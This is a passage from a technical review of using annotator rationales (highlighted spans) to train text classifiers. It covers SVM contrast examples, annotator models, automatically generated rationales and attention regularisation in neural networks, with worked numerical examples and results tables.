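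Neither study shows how many careless workers left. Kutlu and colleagues looked for signs of this in the 43% of their data that remained after a later data loss. Experienced workers made about three quarters of the judgments in both the standard and rationale versions. Their accuracy was 63% without excerpts and 78.5% with them, compared with 61.5% and 74.7% for less experienced workers. The rationale version therefore did not do better just by attracting more experienced people. But a careless worker can also complete 20 tasks and count as experienced, and because both versions paid the same, anyone in a hurry had a reason to avoid the one that looked slower.

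The evidence that requiring a span makes annotators read more carefully is mostly indirect. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowd fact-checking, found that workers tended to make fewer errors when their justifications included text copied from the web page they cited. The difference was small, and conscientious workers may simply be more likely both to copy evidence and to answer correctly.

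Written reasons have worked less well. Kutlu and colleagues cite two studies of them. In a 2017 image-labelling experiment by Chang and colleagues, asking for justifications alone did not improve accuracy. In a 2016 study by Drapeau and colleagues, workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them after seeing an opposing argument. Accuracy generally rose, but buying more labels was a better use of a fixed budget.

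Asking for reasons can also change answers without improving them. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) used language models in place of people in an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing. Asking the models to give a reason before answering changed between a fifth and over a third of their main choices. People may react differently, but the result is a reason to check labels against an independent standard rather than assume that justified answers are better.

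A better experiment would randomly assign workers to a version after they accepted the job, and count everyone who quit. The count matters because quality can be measured only for workers who stay. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), crowd workers marked cells in images. Among those who learned that their work would be thrown away, precise labelling was 7.2% lower and drop-out was 4% higher than in the comparison group. The researchers presumed that the workers who left would have done much worse than those who stayed.

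Having the same people do both versions in random order would also reduce the effect of who chooses which job. Researchers could isolate the fear of being caught by telling some workers that nobody will read their excerpts. They could also ask a control group to paste in an arbitrary sentence, such as the third on the page, which takes some effort but no search for evidence. If only the workers who look for evidence become more accurate, more careful reading is the likely cause.

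### Whether a span shows what moved the annotator

Requiring annotators to mark spans could improve their labels even if the spans are a poor record of how they chose those labels. An annotator may read more carefully, choose a label based on an overall impression, and then look for a phrase to quote.

The 2007 timings are consistent with either account. Combining the two tasks saved time, which suggests that annotators notice usable evidence while deciding on a label, but they might also just remember where to find a good quotation. Marking a span took about as long when the annotator had chosen the label as when Zaidan and colleagues had supplied it (about 20 seconds in both cases for Student A). Finding support for someone else's label was evidently no harder, although the supplied labels were correct and the annotators would usually have chosen them anyway.

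People can also justify wrong labels, which Tan takes as a reason to doubt that human explanations are always valid. The same reason can accompany different labels, as when HateXplain annotators marked identical words but chose different labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes a single annotator who judged a statement once against a text and once against an image. The label changed from "neutral" to "contradiction", but both written explanations depended on whether the scene could be placed in Colorado.

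Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about self-report apply less strongly to highlighting than to written explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on later research to suggest that people may be able to report information involved in their thinking without having access to the process that used it. Highlighting requires only that they report the information. An annotator could correctly mark "horrendous" as counting against a film without knowing how they weighed it against praise for the acting.

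It probably also matters when the annotator marks the span. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators they could highlight phrases as they noticed them, which leaves less time to forget or invent a reason than asking for one after the label is final. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, presents the dispute over people's reports of their own thinking as one that set Nisbett and Wilson against the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who were more willing to use such reports as evidence.

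Eye-tracking avoids asking people for reasons. *WebQAmGaze* (2023) introduced a set of webcam recordings and proposed using gaze in place of hand-marked rationales. But gaze also reflects the effort of reading. People looked longer at longer words, and Brandl and colleagues, who later compared the recordings with marked answers, found that participants who spent more time on a text were more likely to answer the question incorrectly.

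Brandl and colleagues also tested how well machine attributions picked out the marked answers. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output back through its layers to the input words, scored from about 0.67 to 0.96 on the scale where human gaze scored 0.59 to 0.73. The models had learned to output exactly the span that answers the question, whereas a person has to look at much of the paragraph to find it, so the higher scores don't mean that the models' reasons were more human than the readers' own.

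Researchers could more directly test what influences annotators' labels by randomly giving some people a review with the phrase "extraordinarily horrendous" and others the same review without it, then comparing their labels. This would measure the phrase's average effect on readers, but it wouldn't show what influenced the particular annotator who highlighted it, since that person can't read the review for the first time again.

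## Teaching a classifier by deleting the marked spans

In their 2007 training method, Zaidan and colleagues made a contrast example for every span an annotator had marked in a review. Each contrast example was a copy of the review with that span deleted. They then trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy.

This method and its successors of 2008 and 2010 predate large pretrained language models, which learn a good deal about words from unlabelled text before anyone trains them to classify. A classifier of 2007 treated "enjoyable" and "enchanting" as unrelated, and had to learn from the labelled reviews alone that both are praise. Hints about which words matter therefore probably helped it more than they help a modern classifier.

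### How a support vector machine sets its weights

Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine, or SVM, one of the best text classifiers of the time. Like the classifier that gave "seagal" a large negative weight, it adds up word weights, and a total above zero means "positive". In symbols, this score is w·x, where x records which words occur in the review and w holds their weights. (The SVM also adds a constant to every score, which makes no difference to the argument here.)

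Many different sets of weights may sort the training reviews correctly. If each review is a point in space and each set of weights defines a boundary between the positive and negative points, an SVM picks the set whose boundary has the widest empty band around it. According to the textbook chapter *Support vector machines and machine learning on documents* (2009), this helps because points close to the boundary are the least certain decisions, and with a wide band, a slight variation in a document will not change its label.

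To find this boundary, the algorithm requires every positive training review to score at least 1 and every negative one to score −1 or lower. Among the sets of weights that meet this requirement, it chooses the one with the smallest ½‖w‖², which is half the sum of the squared weights. Smaller weights give a wider band because the band's width is 2/‖w‖.

Some reviews cannot meet the requirement, or could do so only with very large weights. The algorithm therefore allows each review some slack, ξ, which is the amount by which its score falls short, and charges for it at a rate C. It minimises the total cost:

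½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the slack)

With a high C, the classifier fits the training reviews closely. With a low C, it can ignore a few odd ones.

### Turning a marked span into a constraint

Let x be a positive review and v a copy of it with one marked span deleted. Zaidan and colleagues added this requirement:

w·x − w·v ≥ µ

Deleting the marked span has to lower the score of a positive review by at least µ, or raise the score of a negative review by at least µ. The classifier can still label the shortened copy of a positive review positive, since a glowing review with one compliment removed is still favourable.

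Some spans are poor hints, so these constraints have slack as well, charged at a separate rate, C_contrast. The requirement becomes w·x − w·v ≥ µ(1 − ξ), and the total cost becomes:

½‖w‖² + C × (slack for reviews) + C_contrast × (slack for contrast examples)

Zaidan and colleagues chose µ, C and C_contrast by testing different values on reviews left out of training. Their annotator had marked eight or nine spans per review, so 1,600 reviews produced roughly 13,700 contrast constraints.

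Existing SVM software can handle all of this. Dividing the requirement by µ gives:

w·(x − v)/µ ≥ 1 − ξ

This requirement has the same form as the one for an ordinary positive review. A programmer can therefore add (x − v)/µ to the training set as a "pseudo-example" with the review's label, and use C_contrast as the penalty weight on its slack.

Subtracting v from x leaves only the words that disappear when the span is deleted, so a pseudo-example is in effect a short review made up of marked words. Zaidan and colleagues recorded only whether a word occurred in a review, not how often. If a review contains "great" twice and the annotator marks one of them, "great" is in both x and v and cancels out, so the span has no direct effect on that word's weight.

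### A worked example

Suppose a positive review contains only two words that the classifier knows, "enjoy" and "hospital", and the annotator marks "enjoy". The contrast example then contains only "hospital". The table compares two pairs of weights, with µ and C_contrast both set to 1.

| | "enjoy" 0.6, "hospital" 0.5 | "enjoy" 1.0, "hospital" 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the review (at least 1 required) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
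| Score of the copy without "enjoy" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Drop in score (at least 1 required) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Slack needed | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cost of the weights, ½‖w‖² | 0.305 | 0.505 |
| Total cost | 0.705 | 0.505 |

Both pairs of weights give the review a high enough score. In an ordinary SVM, which has no contrast constraint, 0.6 and 0.5 would be the better pair because they incur a smaller penalty. The penalty would be smaller still with 0.5 for each word, since a single review gives no reason to weight one word more than the other.

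The contrast constraint favors putting more weight on "enjoy". With weights of 0.6 and 0.5, deleting "enjoy" lowers the score by only 0.6, which is 0.4 less than required. The penalty for this slack makes weights of 1.0 and 0.1 the better choice. If C_contrast were below 0.5, the penalty would be too small to justify changing the weights.

The constraint applies only to "enjoy". "Hospital" loses weight indirectly, because once "enjoy" is enough to bring the score to 1, any weight on "hospital" adds an unnecessary penalty. In a real set of reviews, "hospital" could keep its weight if it helped to classify other reviews. The method makes marked words count for more, but it doesn't stop the classifier from using unmarked ones.

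### How much the contrast examples helped

With 1,600 training reviews, contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. The test set had only 200 reviews, so this meant classifying about seven more correctly. But Zaidan and colleagues averaged the results over nine overlapping training sets, and the difference was statistically significant.

They also tried using the spans for only some of the training reviews:

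| Training reviews | No spans | Spans in half the reviews | Spans in all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the gain came from the first half of the marked reviews. A classifier trained on 800 reviews, 400 of them with spans, did slightly better than one trained on 1,600 reviews without spans. Marking spans roughly doubled the annotation time per review, so the 800 reviews would have taken about as long to annotate as 1,200 with labels only. On this data, marking spans was probably a better use of time than labeling more reviews.

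Keeping a random share of the spans in every review worked about as well as keeping all the spans in a share of the reviews. Zaidan and colleagues suspected that a "lazy" annotator, who marks only the most noticeable phrases, might be better than a thorough one. Such phrases are quick to find and may be the most useful for learning. Deleting spans at random could not test whether they are more useful.

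Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016) reimplemented the method in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* and found a smaller gain, with accuracy rising from 86.4% to 88.9%. They tested on all 1,800 marked reviews in turn, which gives a steadier estimate than a single set of 200.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the contrast method on four sets of medical articles, judging whether a clinical trial was at risk of bias, for instance because patients knew which treatment they were getting. They compared it with two ordinary SVMs, one using single words and one using word pairs. The contrast method beat the better SVM by half a point on one set, tied with it on another, and was 1.0 and 2.3 points worse on the other two.

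One likely reason is that the articles had very few marked passages. They averaged about 300 sentences and at most 0.31 rationales each, while the film reviews averaged 33 sentences and 8 rationales. At least two thirds of the articles in each set therefore had no rationale to delete.

### Training on the spans alone or on the rest

Zaidan and colleagues used ordinary SVMs to test whether the marked spans alone were enough to train a good classifier. An SVM trained only on the spans did significantly worse than one trained on the full text of the reviews. An SVM trained on the reviews with the spans removed also did significantly worse than the full-text SVM, but better than the spans-only one. Treating each span as a separate training example improved the spans-only result somewhat, but it stayed below the full-text result.

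The test reviews were complete in every case, which helps to explain both failures. Deleting the spans removes much of the best evidence from the training reviews. If "horrendous" seldom appears in training, the classifier cannot learn a suitable weight for it, but the word still appears in test reviews. Some evidence remains in the training reviews because the annotator was told to mark enough support rather than all of it.

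Training on spans alone leaves out everything the annotator did not mark, including weaker signs of the reviewer's opinion and words like "spielberg" that merely correlate with the label. The words inside the spans can also mislead the classifier. One of the sample spans in the guidelines complains about a film by listing its clichés: "A woman in peril. A confrontation. An explosion." A classifier trained only on such fragments may learn a negative weight for "explosion" and then apply it to every plot summary that mentions one. Training on full reviews also gives it examples of explosions in films that people liked.

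The contrast method avoids both problems because the classifier still trains on the complete reviews, and the spans only add to what it learns. But some of the accuracy gained from the full text may come from words like "spielberg".

### Modelling how annotators choose spans

Deleting a marked region from an image is harder than deleting words from a text. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, point out that an image has no neutral value to put in place of the deleted pixels. Donahue and Grauman, in *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition*, later avoided this problem by describing each image as a collection of small visual features, each with a position. They made the contrast example by removing the features inside the region the annotator outlined, such as the sink in a picture of a kitchen.

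Zaidan and Eisner's own solution was to do without contrast examples. Their program learns to predict the spans as well as the labels. It looks for word weights, θ, and a description of the annotator's marking habits, φ, that together make the annotator's work as probable as possible. For each review, this probability has two parts:

p(label | text, θ) × p(spans | text, label, θ, φ)

The program multiplies the results for all the reviews. An ordinary classifier, which here turns the sum of the word weights into a probability, predicts the label. A model of the annotator predicts the spans. This model also depends on θ, so the spans influence the classifier. If the annotator keeps marking "enchanting" in positive reviews, those spans are more probable when "enchanting" has a large positive weight. Training therefore raises the weight, even if the labels then fit slightly less well. To label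 a new review, the program uses only the classifier.

The model of the annotator has two parts. The first, which Zaidan and Eisner call the "channel model", links marking to the word weights, so that an annotator is more likely to mark a word that strongly supports the label. In a positive review, for example, the odds of marking "succeeds", which had a weight of 0.13, were about seven times the odds of marking a word with a weight of zero. The second part, the "language model" (in an older and narrower sense than today's), describes what spans usually look like, including their length and whether they end at punctuation. It can explain why someone who marks "the romance was enchanting" includes "the" and "was", so these words don't need large weights.

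Zaidan and Eisner deliberately left out an obvious predictor of the spans: which words the annotator tends to mark. Including it would have predicted the spans better, but the model could then have fit the marks on "great" by learning that this annotator marks "great", without changing the classifier's weight for the word.

Zaidan and Eisner also had to limit the influence of the spans. For 100 reviews, the program has to predict 100 labels but make about 74,000 predictions about whether a word is marked. When both kinds of prediction counted equally, the program became better at predicting spans but noticeably worse at classifying reviews. They therefore reduced the weight of the span predictions, typically by a factor of 50 to 300.

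They tested the method on four annotators' markings of the same 100 training reviews. The table shows accuracy on the 200 test reviews:

| Annotator | SVM | SVM with contrast examples | 2008 classifier without spans | 2008 classifier with spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 72% | 75% | 71% | 76% |
| A3 | 72% | 73% | 73% | 76% |
| A4 | 72% | 74% | 71% | 77% |
| A5 | 70% | 72% | 70% | 74% |

The spans added three to six points with the 2008 method and one to three with contrast examples. One point is two test reviews, so the figures for individual annotators are rough, but the direction is the same for all four annotators. With larger training sets, the 2008 method stayed ahead, but its lead was not statistically significant at some sizes, including the full 1,600 reviews.

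Learning each annotator's habits separately usually helped. With A0's spans, accuracy was 76% when the program used A0's own habits and 73% or 74% when it used someone else's. Zaidan and Eisner conclude that another annotator's habits are better than nothing. But with A3's spans, two of the three sets of habits learned from other annotators left accuracy at 73%, the same as without spans.

The method can learn from annotators who disagree. If one person calls a mixed review positive and marks the praise, and another calls it negative and marks the complaints, the labels conflict, but both sets of spans help the classifier learn word weights.

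The accuracy gains don't depend on annotators knowing how they classify, although Zaidan and Eisner justify their approach by saying that annotators have some introspective knowledge of this. An annotator who looked for phrases only after choosing a label would still mark words that tend to go with that label, and a classifier would benefit in the same way.

### Rationales generated without annotators

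Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, asked whether the contrast method needed human spans at all. They generated rationales for the same film reviews in three ways:

- OpinionFinder, an existing program trained on news articles, picked out words that expressed positive or negative opinions. The researchers extended each word to its whole sentence and kept the sentence if its opinion agreed with the review's label.
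- A hand-made list of about 8,000 positive, negative and neutral words took the place of OpinionFinder, with the same steps afterwards.
- As a control, a program picked a quarter of the sentences in each review at random, which is about the share that contains human spans.

They then trained SVMs with contrast examples made from each kind of rationale. The overlap scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of generated rationales that matched human ones with the share of human rationales that were matched.

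| Rationales | Accuracy | Overlap with human spans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | n/a |
| Human | 91.6% | n/a |
| OpinionFinder | 91.8% | 49.5 |
| Word list | 91.4% | 52.6 |
| Random sentences | 90.0% | 27.3 |
| OpinionFinder and human together | 92.5% | n/a |

The rationales from OpinionFinder and the word list helped about as much as the human ones, with no statistically significant difference. But the classifier still relied on human knowledge, because people had written the word list and annotated the news articles used to train OpinionFinder. For film reviews, these resources already captured which words express praise or complaint, so annotators didn't need to mark them again in each review. A task without such resources, such as judging the risk of bias in a clinical trial, might still need human spans.

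The random sentences produced almost half of the gain from human spans, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the classifier learns from an annotator's reasons. A likely explanation is that every pseudo-example is a short text with the review's label, and even a random sentence from a positive review is more likely to contain praise than one from a negative review. Some of the benefit credited to human spans in 2007 may therefore have come from breaking long reviews into shorter pieces. The rest of the gain, about 1.6 points, seems to depend on choosing the right passages.

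Random sentences did even better on reviews of books, DVDs, videos and kitchen appliances. They raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points, about as much as the rationales from OpinionFinder and the word list. Yessenalina and colleagues suggest that almost any sentence in a short, focused product review is a good rationale. These reviews averaged six to nine sentences, compared with 31 for the film reviews. Nobody had marked spans in the product reviews by hand, so we don't know whether human rationales would have helped more.

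Human spans can also be too subtle for a classifier that only adds up word weights. In one positive film review, the annotator marked a passage saying that the film was "just about impossible to hate". Readers can tell that this is praise, but the contrast method turns it into a tiny positive review containing "impossible" and "hate", which pushes the weights of both words in the wrong direction. OpinionFinder missed the passage, which probably helped the classifier.

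A more recent method for neural classifiers uses random selections differently. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) train a classifier to respond more strongly to the human rationale than to random words from the same text. Their main aim is to make machine rationales more like human ones while losing as little accuracy as possible, whereas Zaidan and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy.

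## Training neural classifiers on marked spans

A support vector machine has one weight per word, so Zaidan and colleagues could use a marked span to raise the weight of "enchanting" directly. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and mixes the vectors over several layers. The effect of a word therefore depends on its neighbours, and no single weight controls it, so researchers have to use the spans in another way.

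Several methods do this through the loss, the number that training reduces. For a classifier, the loss on a text is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9 and 0.693 when p is 0.5.

### Giving more weight to likely rationales

Zhang and colleagues built the first neural text classifier to learn from rationales. It splits a document into sentences, computes a vector for each and trains in two steps. In the first step, it learns to sort sentences into three classes: rationales for a positive label, rationales for a negative label, and all other sentences. The loss for this step is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a sentence's correct class.

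In the second step the network learns to label whole documents, using the ordinary label loss. It represents a document as a weighted sum of its sentences:

document vector = sum of (sentence vector × the larger of p_pos and p_neg)

Here p_pos and p_neg are the estimated probabilities that the sentence is a positive or a negative rationale. If "the romance was enchanting" has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05, its vector gets a weight of 0.8. A plot summary sentence with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05 gets a weight of 0.1. The network estimates these probabilities itself, so new documents don't have to be marked.

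On the film reviews, this network was 90.4% accurate. The same network was 87.1% accurate when it added up the sentence vectors without weighting them, and 86.7% when it learned sentence weights from the document labels alone. On the four sets of medical articles, where contrast examples had mostly failed, the method also beat the best model trained without spans, by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that picking out the important sentences helps most in long documents like these.

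The method is coarse, however. Zhang and colleagues had to extend the marked phrases in the film reviews to whole sentences, so the network never learned which words in each sentence the annotator had marked. The network also scores each sentence separately, so it could miss one that is evidence only when read with the sentence before it.

### Penalising attributions that differ from the span

Explanation regularisation works on single words. It adds a second term to the loss:

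L = L_cls + λ × L_expl

L_cls is the label loss. L_expl measures how far an attribution method's scores differ from the human rationale, and λ weights this difference. Many studies use attention as the attribution method, and some use gradients.

Suppose a positive review reads "Spielberg directs enchanting romance" and the annotator marks only "enchanting". The target is then 1 for that word and 0 for the other three. The table compares two states the network might reach in training. L_expl is the average squared difference between attention and target.

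| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on "Spielberg" | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Attention on "directs" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Attention on "enchanting" | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Attention on "romance" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| L_cls | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| L_expl | 0.255 | 0.030 |
| Total loss with λ = 1 | 0.360 | 0.253 |
| Total loss with λ = 0.1 | 0.131 | 0.226 |

Training favours state B when λ is 1 and state A when λ is 0.1. In state B, the network attends to the marked word but gives the correct label a lower probability than in state A. The two states tie when λ is about 0.52.

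Training a classifier to match marked spans more closely may barely improve its labels. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for departing from the marked spans, using a dataset of 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments. The spans justified moral labels such as harm or betrayal. Token F1, which measures the match with the spans, rose by 0.05, but accuracy in detecting offensive comments rose by only 0.0004, less than one comment in a test set of about 700.

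The penalty also treats every unmarked word as irrelevant. When annotators mark only enough evidence to support the label, this pushes attention away from valid evidence they left unmarked. The 2007 contrast method did not discourage the use of unmarked words. *Disagreeing Rationales* adds that this kind of training usually assumes one correct label and one majority-vote rationale, even where annotators reasonably disagree about both. A low penalty shows only that the attention scores match the span, so researchers have to test separately whether the predicted label depends on the marked words.

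### Predicting the spans as a second task

A network can also learn to predict the spans. It gets a second output, which estimates for each word the probability that an annotator marked it. The loss becomes:

L = L_cls + λ × (average over all words of −ln p for the correct choice, marked or unmarked)

The label and evidence outputs share most of the network. Learning to find the evidence is meant to improve the shared layers and so make the predicted labels more accurate.

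Zaidan and Eisner's 2008 model predicted spans from the classifier's own word weights, so learning about the spans always changed the classifier. But a neural network with separate outputs for labels and spans can learn to find the spans without using what it learns to choose labels. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) suggests this as one reason why an earlier study got better results from penalising attention than from adding span prediction as a second task. The 2025 paper's own gains varied by task and model.

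### Adding spans as separate training texts

The simplest method adds the marked spans to the training set as separate texts, without changing the network or the loss. If an annotator marks "the romance was enchanting" in a positive review, that phrase becomes a new training text with the label "positive". The drawback is that these fragments look quite unlike the complete documents the classifier will have to label.

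*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of using spans before the main study. The task was to read a pathology report and name the part of the body where the cancer began. The base model was Clinical Longformer, a language model pretrained on medical text. Macro F1 averages the model's F1 scores for each cancer site, so a rare site counts as much as a common one.

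| Use of the spans | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.547 |
| Separate training texts | 0.885 | 0.562 |
| Second task | 0.881 | 0.525 |
| Extra attention layer guided by the spans | 0.897 | 0.573 |

Metzner and colleagues chose separate training texts for the main study because combining them with a stronger version of the model gave the best result (0.902 and 0.592). The guided attention layer's apparent advantage in the last row of the table may come from having another layer rather than from the spans, since the stronger version, which has a different extra attention layer, reached 0.898 without any spans.

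### When the spans improve accuracy

Gains like those of 2016 were hard to repeat with pretrained models. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) observed that most attempts had failed to improve accuracy significantly, and studied the marked spans to find out why. They used three ERASER datasets: MultiRC (reading comprehension), FEVER (checking claims) and e-SNLI (the relation between two sentences).

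In one study, researchers first trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on full texts and then tested it on the human rationales alone. On MultiRC, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.9%, so the unmarked text must have been interfering with its predictions, and a network that learned to find the marked words could do better. In one MultiRC story, Susan phones all her friends to invite them to a party, and the question is how many people she called. A model that selected its own rationale left out the statement that she has five friends and got the answer wrong. The same model answered correctly when given the human rationale.

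When BERT was given only the marked words, its accuracy on FEVER fell slightly, from 90.2% to 89.4%. On e-SNLI it fell from 89.7% to 73.9%, but BERT had never trained on such fragments, which puts the rationales at a disadvantage. When Carton and colleagues also trained it on the marked words, it scored close to 100%. They attribute this mainly to the annotation instructions, which differed by label. For instance, annotators marked words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair, so the position of the marks can reveal the label.

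The next step was to train a network to find the spans. Carton and colleagues used a select-then-predict classifier, in which one part selects words and a second part predicts the label from those words alone. Its loss combines the label loss with a penalty for each word on which the selection differs from the human rationale. This standard version did worse than plain BERT on two of the three datasets:

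| Accuracy | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no spans | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Standard select-then-predict, trained on spans | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best modified version | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

One problem is that the standard loss penalizes missed and superfluous words equally. On MultiRC, the rationales lost their advantage over the full text once about 40% of the marked words were missing, but adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. About a quarter of the MultiRC rationales also led BERT to the wrong label, and in 27% of these cases BERT labeled the full text correctly.

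Carton and colleagues tried four changes:

- a heavier penalty for missing a marked word
- selecting whole sentences instead of single words
- tagging words as important or unimportant, without hiding the unimportant ones
- ignoring human rationales from which BERT could not predict the correct label

The heavier penalty helped most consistently. Tagging helped on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI, and selecting whole sentences helped only on MultiRC. Ignoring the misleading rationales made no clear difference on MultiRC and reduced accuracy on the other two, possibly because it left the classifier less to learn from.

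The best combinations beat BERT by 3.1, 1.3 and 0.4 points, though the smallest gain was not statistically significant. Carton and colleagues picked each winner from 72 variants (36 for e-SNLI), which tends to exaggerate small gains. Still, the biggest gain came on MultiRC, where the human rationales had been most useful to BERT in the first test. That test requires few resources and could help a researcher decide whether to train on spans. All three tasks compare a text with a question or claim, so the results may not apply to reviews, where opinions are scattered through the text and many marked phrases repeat the same point.

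### What an explanation can tell a pretrained model

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, give a more general account of three roles that an explanation can play in training. It can be a target for the model to predict, as when it predicts spans as a second task, an extra input, or a prior, which here means a preference for some ways of solving the task over others. The contrast examples of 2007 and explanation regularisation are both priors.

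Hase and Bansal's own method retrieves explanations that people wrote for similar training texts and gives them to the classifier along with each new text. They first tried this on an artificial task. Each example was a row of 20 numbers, and the label depended on which of two numbers, such as 80 and 40, occurred more often. The first two entries in the row determined which pair to compare, and the explanation listed the candidate pairs.

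With 5,000 examples, the model was about 62% accurate without explanations and 98% accurate with retrieved explanations. With ten times as many examples but no explanations, it reached only 87%. Explanations can therefore improve accuracy far more than extra labels when they supply information that is hard to infer from the examples.

On three real datasets, including e-SNLI, retrieval changed accuracy by between −0.35 and +0.63 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Increasing one dataset's training data from 5,000 to 10,000 texts raised accuracy by about 1.3 points. This comparison puts explanations at a slight disadvantage, because two of the datasets had only 169 and 203 explanations for up to 68,124 and 7,016 training texts, respectively.

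Hase and Bansal list six conditions for a model to learn successfully from explanations. The most general is that the explanation must help the model infer something relevant that it could not infer as well from the text alone. The explanations must also be relevant to texts other than the ones they were written for, and the model must be able to learn how to interpret them. The remaining three concern retrieval. The link between a new text and the right explanations must be easy to compute, and the classifier and the retrieval system must each work reasonably well before the other can learn from it.

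These experiments used written explanations, but the first condition applies equally to spans. A pretrained model has already learned that "enchanting" is praise, so marking the word adds little information. The model may learn more from the absence of a mark on "Spielberg", since pretraining cannot identify which correlations in a particular collection are accidental.

Even so, showing a model which inputs matter may not be enough. In one version of the number task, the explanation listed only the two numbers that determined the label, yet accuracy stayed at about 75%, the level a model would reach by also counting an irrelevant pair. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as a person would, because the explanation was just two more numbers at the end of the input row. A penalty on attributions avoids this problem by building the interpretation into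 the loss.

### More spans or more labels

Few studies compare adding spans with adding an equal number of labels. Metzner and colleagues did so on a large scale, using 128,649 pathology reports from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah and 99,125 rationales marked by specialists. There were 69 possible cancer sites. The training set contained 87,252 of the reports and 96,679 of the rationales. Training reports averaged 594 words, and rationales averaged about 14.

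Metzner and colleagues trained two models, a base model and a stronger version with an extra layer that attends to phrases. As a control, they added 96,679 labelled reports with the same mix of cancer sites instead of the rationales. They also tried to select good rationales by sufficiency, which compares the model's confidence in its prediction given the full report with its confidence given only the rationale. In most studies, sufficiency is the fall in confidence, so a low score is good, but Metzner and colleagues reverse the scale so that 1 means no fall.

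| Added to the 87,252 reports | Base: accuracy | Base: macro F1 | Stronger: accuracy | Stronger: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| All 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| 94,176 rationales with sufficiency above 0.2 | 0.890 | 0.586 | 0.904 | 0.620 |
| 80,950 rationales with sufficiency above 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.580 | 0.904 | 0.610 |
| 96,679 labelled reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

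For the base model, adding all the rationales produced about 70 more correct answers on 22,012 test reports, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding reports produced about 400 more. The stronger model gained 0.004 in accuracy from rationales and 0.008 from reports. Its two gains were closer on macro F1, but these figures are less certain than the published error margins suggest, because the margins weight all test reports equally, whereas macro F1 gives a site with fewer than ten test reports the same weight as breast cancer. Selecting rationales by sufficiency had no consistent effect.

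A further experiment suggests that the rationales added so little because the rest of the report contains enough other signs of where the cancer began. The base model was 88.5% accurate after training on full reports and 88.1% after training on reports with the rationales removed. Removing them made no difference to the stronger model's accuracy. Training on the rationales alone reduced accuracy to about 80% for the base model and 78% for the stronger one.

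Metzner and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants accuracy should label more reports rather than mark spans. But the way the rationales were collected favours the control. Specialists marked them while checking an automatic coding system. They reviewed about 10% of the reports that the system had coded with high confidence, and marked a span only when they disagreed with its first choice of diagnosis. The reports with rationales are therefore mostly ones the system got wrong.

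Those same reports made up the original training set, while almost 90% of the test reports were a random sample of reports without rationales. The control reports were also chosen at random, except that they matched the mix of sites. Adding them gave the models more text, and this text was more like the test set. Some of their advantage may come from this similarity. A fairer test would draw all the reports from the same population before anyone marks spans.

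Labeling a new report and marking a span also take different amounts of work. To label a new report, someone has to read several hundred words and choose among 69 sites. A specialist who has just corrected a diagnosis has already read the report and only needs to highlight a phrase. Metzner and colleagues did not measure annotation time, but their figures allow a rough estimate of when marking spans would save time. If accuracy rose in proportion to the number of reports added, about 16,000 new reports would match the base model's gain from all the rationales, and about 48,000 would match the stronger model's. To save time, marking a span would then have to take less than a sixth as long as labeling a new report for the base model, or less than half as long for the stronger one. The true thresholds are probably lower, since the first extra reports usually help most.

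Annotation times from other tasks fall on both sides of these thresholds. Pasting in an excerpt took experienced crowd workers very little extra time, while marking phrases in a film review took about as long as labelling another review. Metzner and colleagues agree with the 2007 study that marking spans is most worthwhile when annotators do it while choosing the label. In a cancer registry, though, registrars label the reports anyway, so a researcher may get extra labels without any additional annotation work.

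### Few spans, few labels and larger models

Metzner and colleagues trained models on all 87,252 labelled reports but added only 100, 500 or about 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancer sites. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the results for single sites were erratic. The base model's F1 for thyroid cancer rose from 0 without rationales to 0.23 with 100, then fell to 0.09 with 1,000. The experiment did not test small training sets, where spans might be expected to help most.

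Zaidan and Eisner still show the clearest gains with little data, using 100 film reviews, but their classifier had no pretraining. Hase and Bansal used a pretrained model with 5,000 e-SNLI pairs and found that retrieving written explanations added 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

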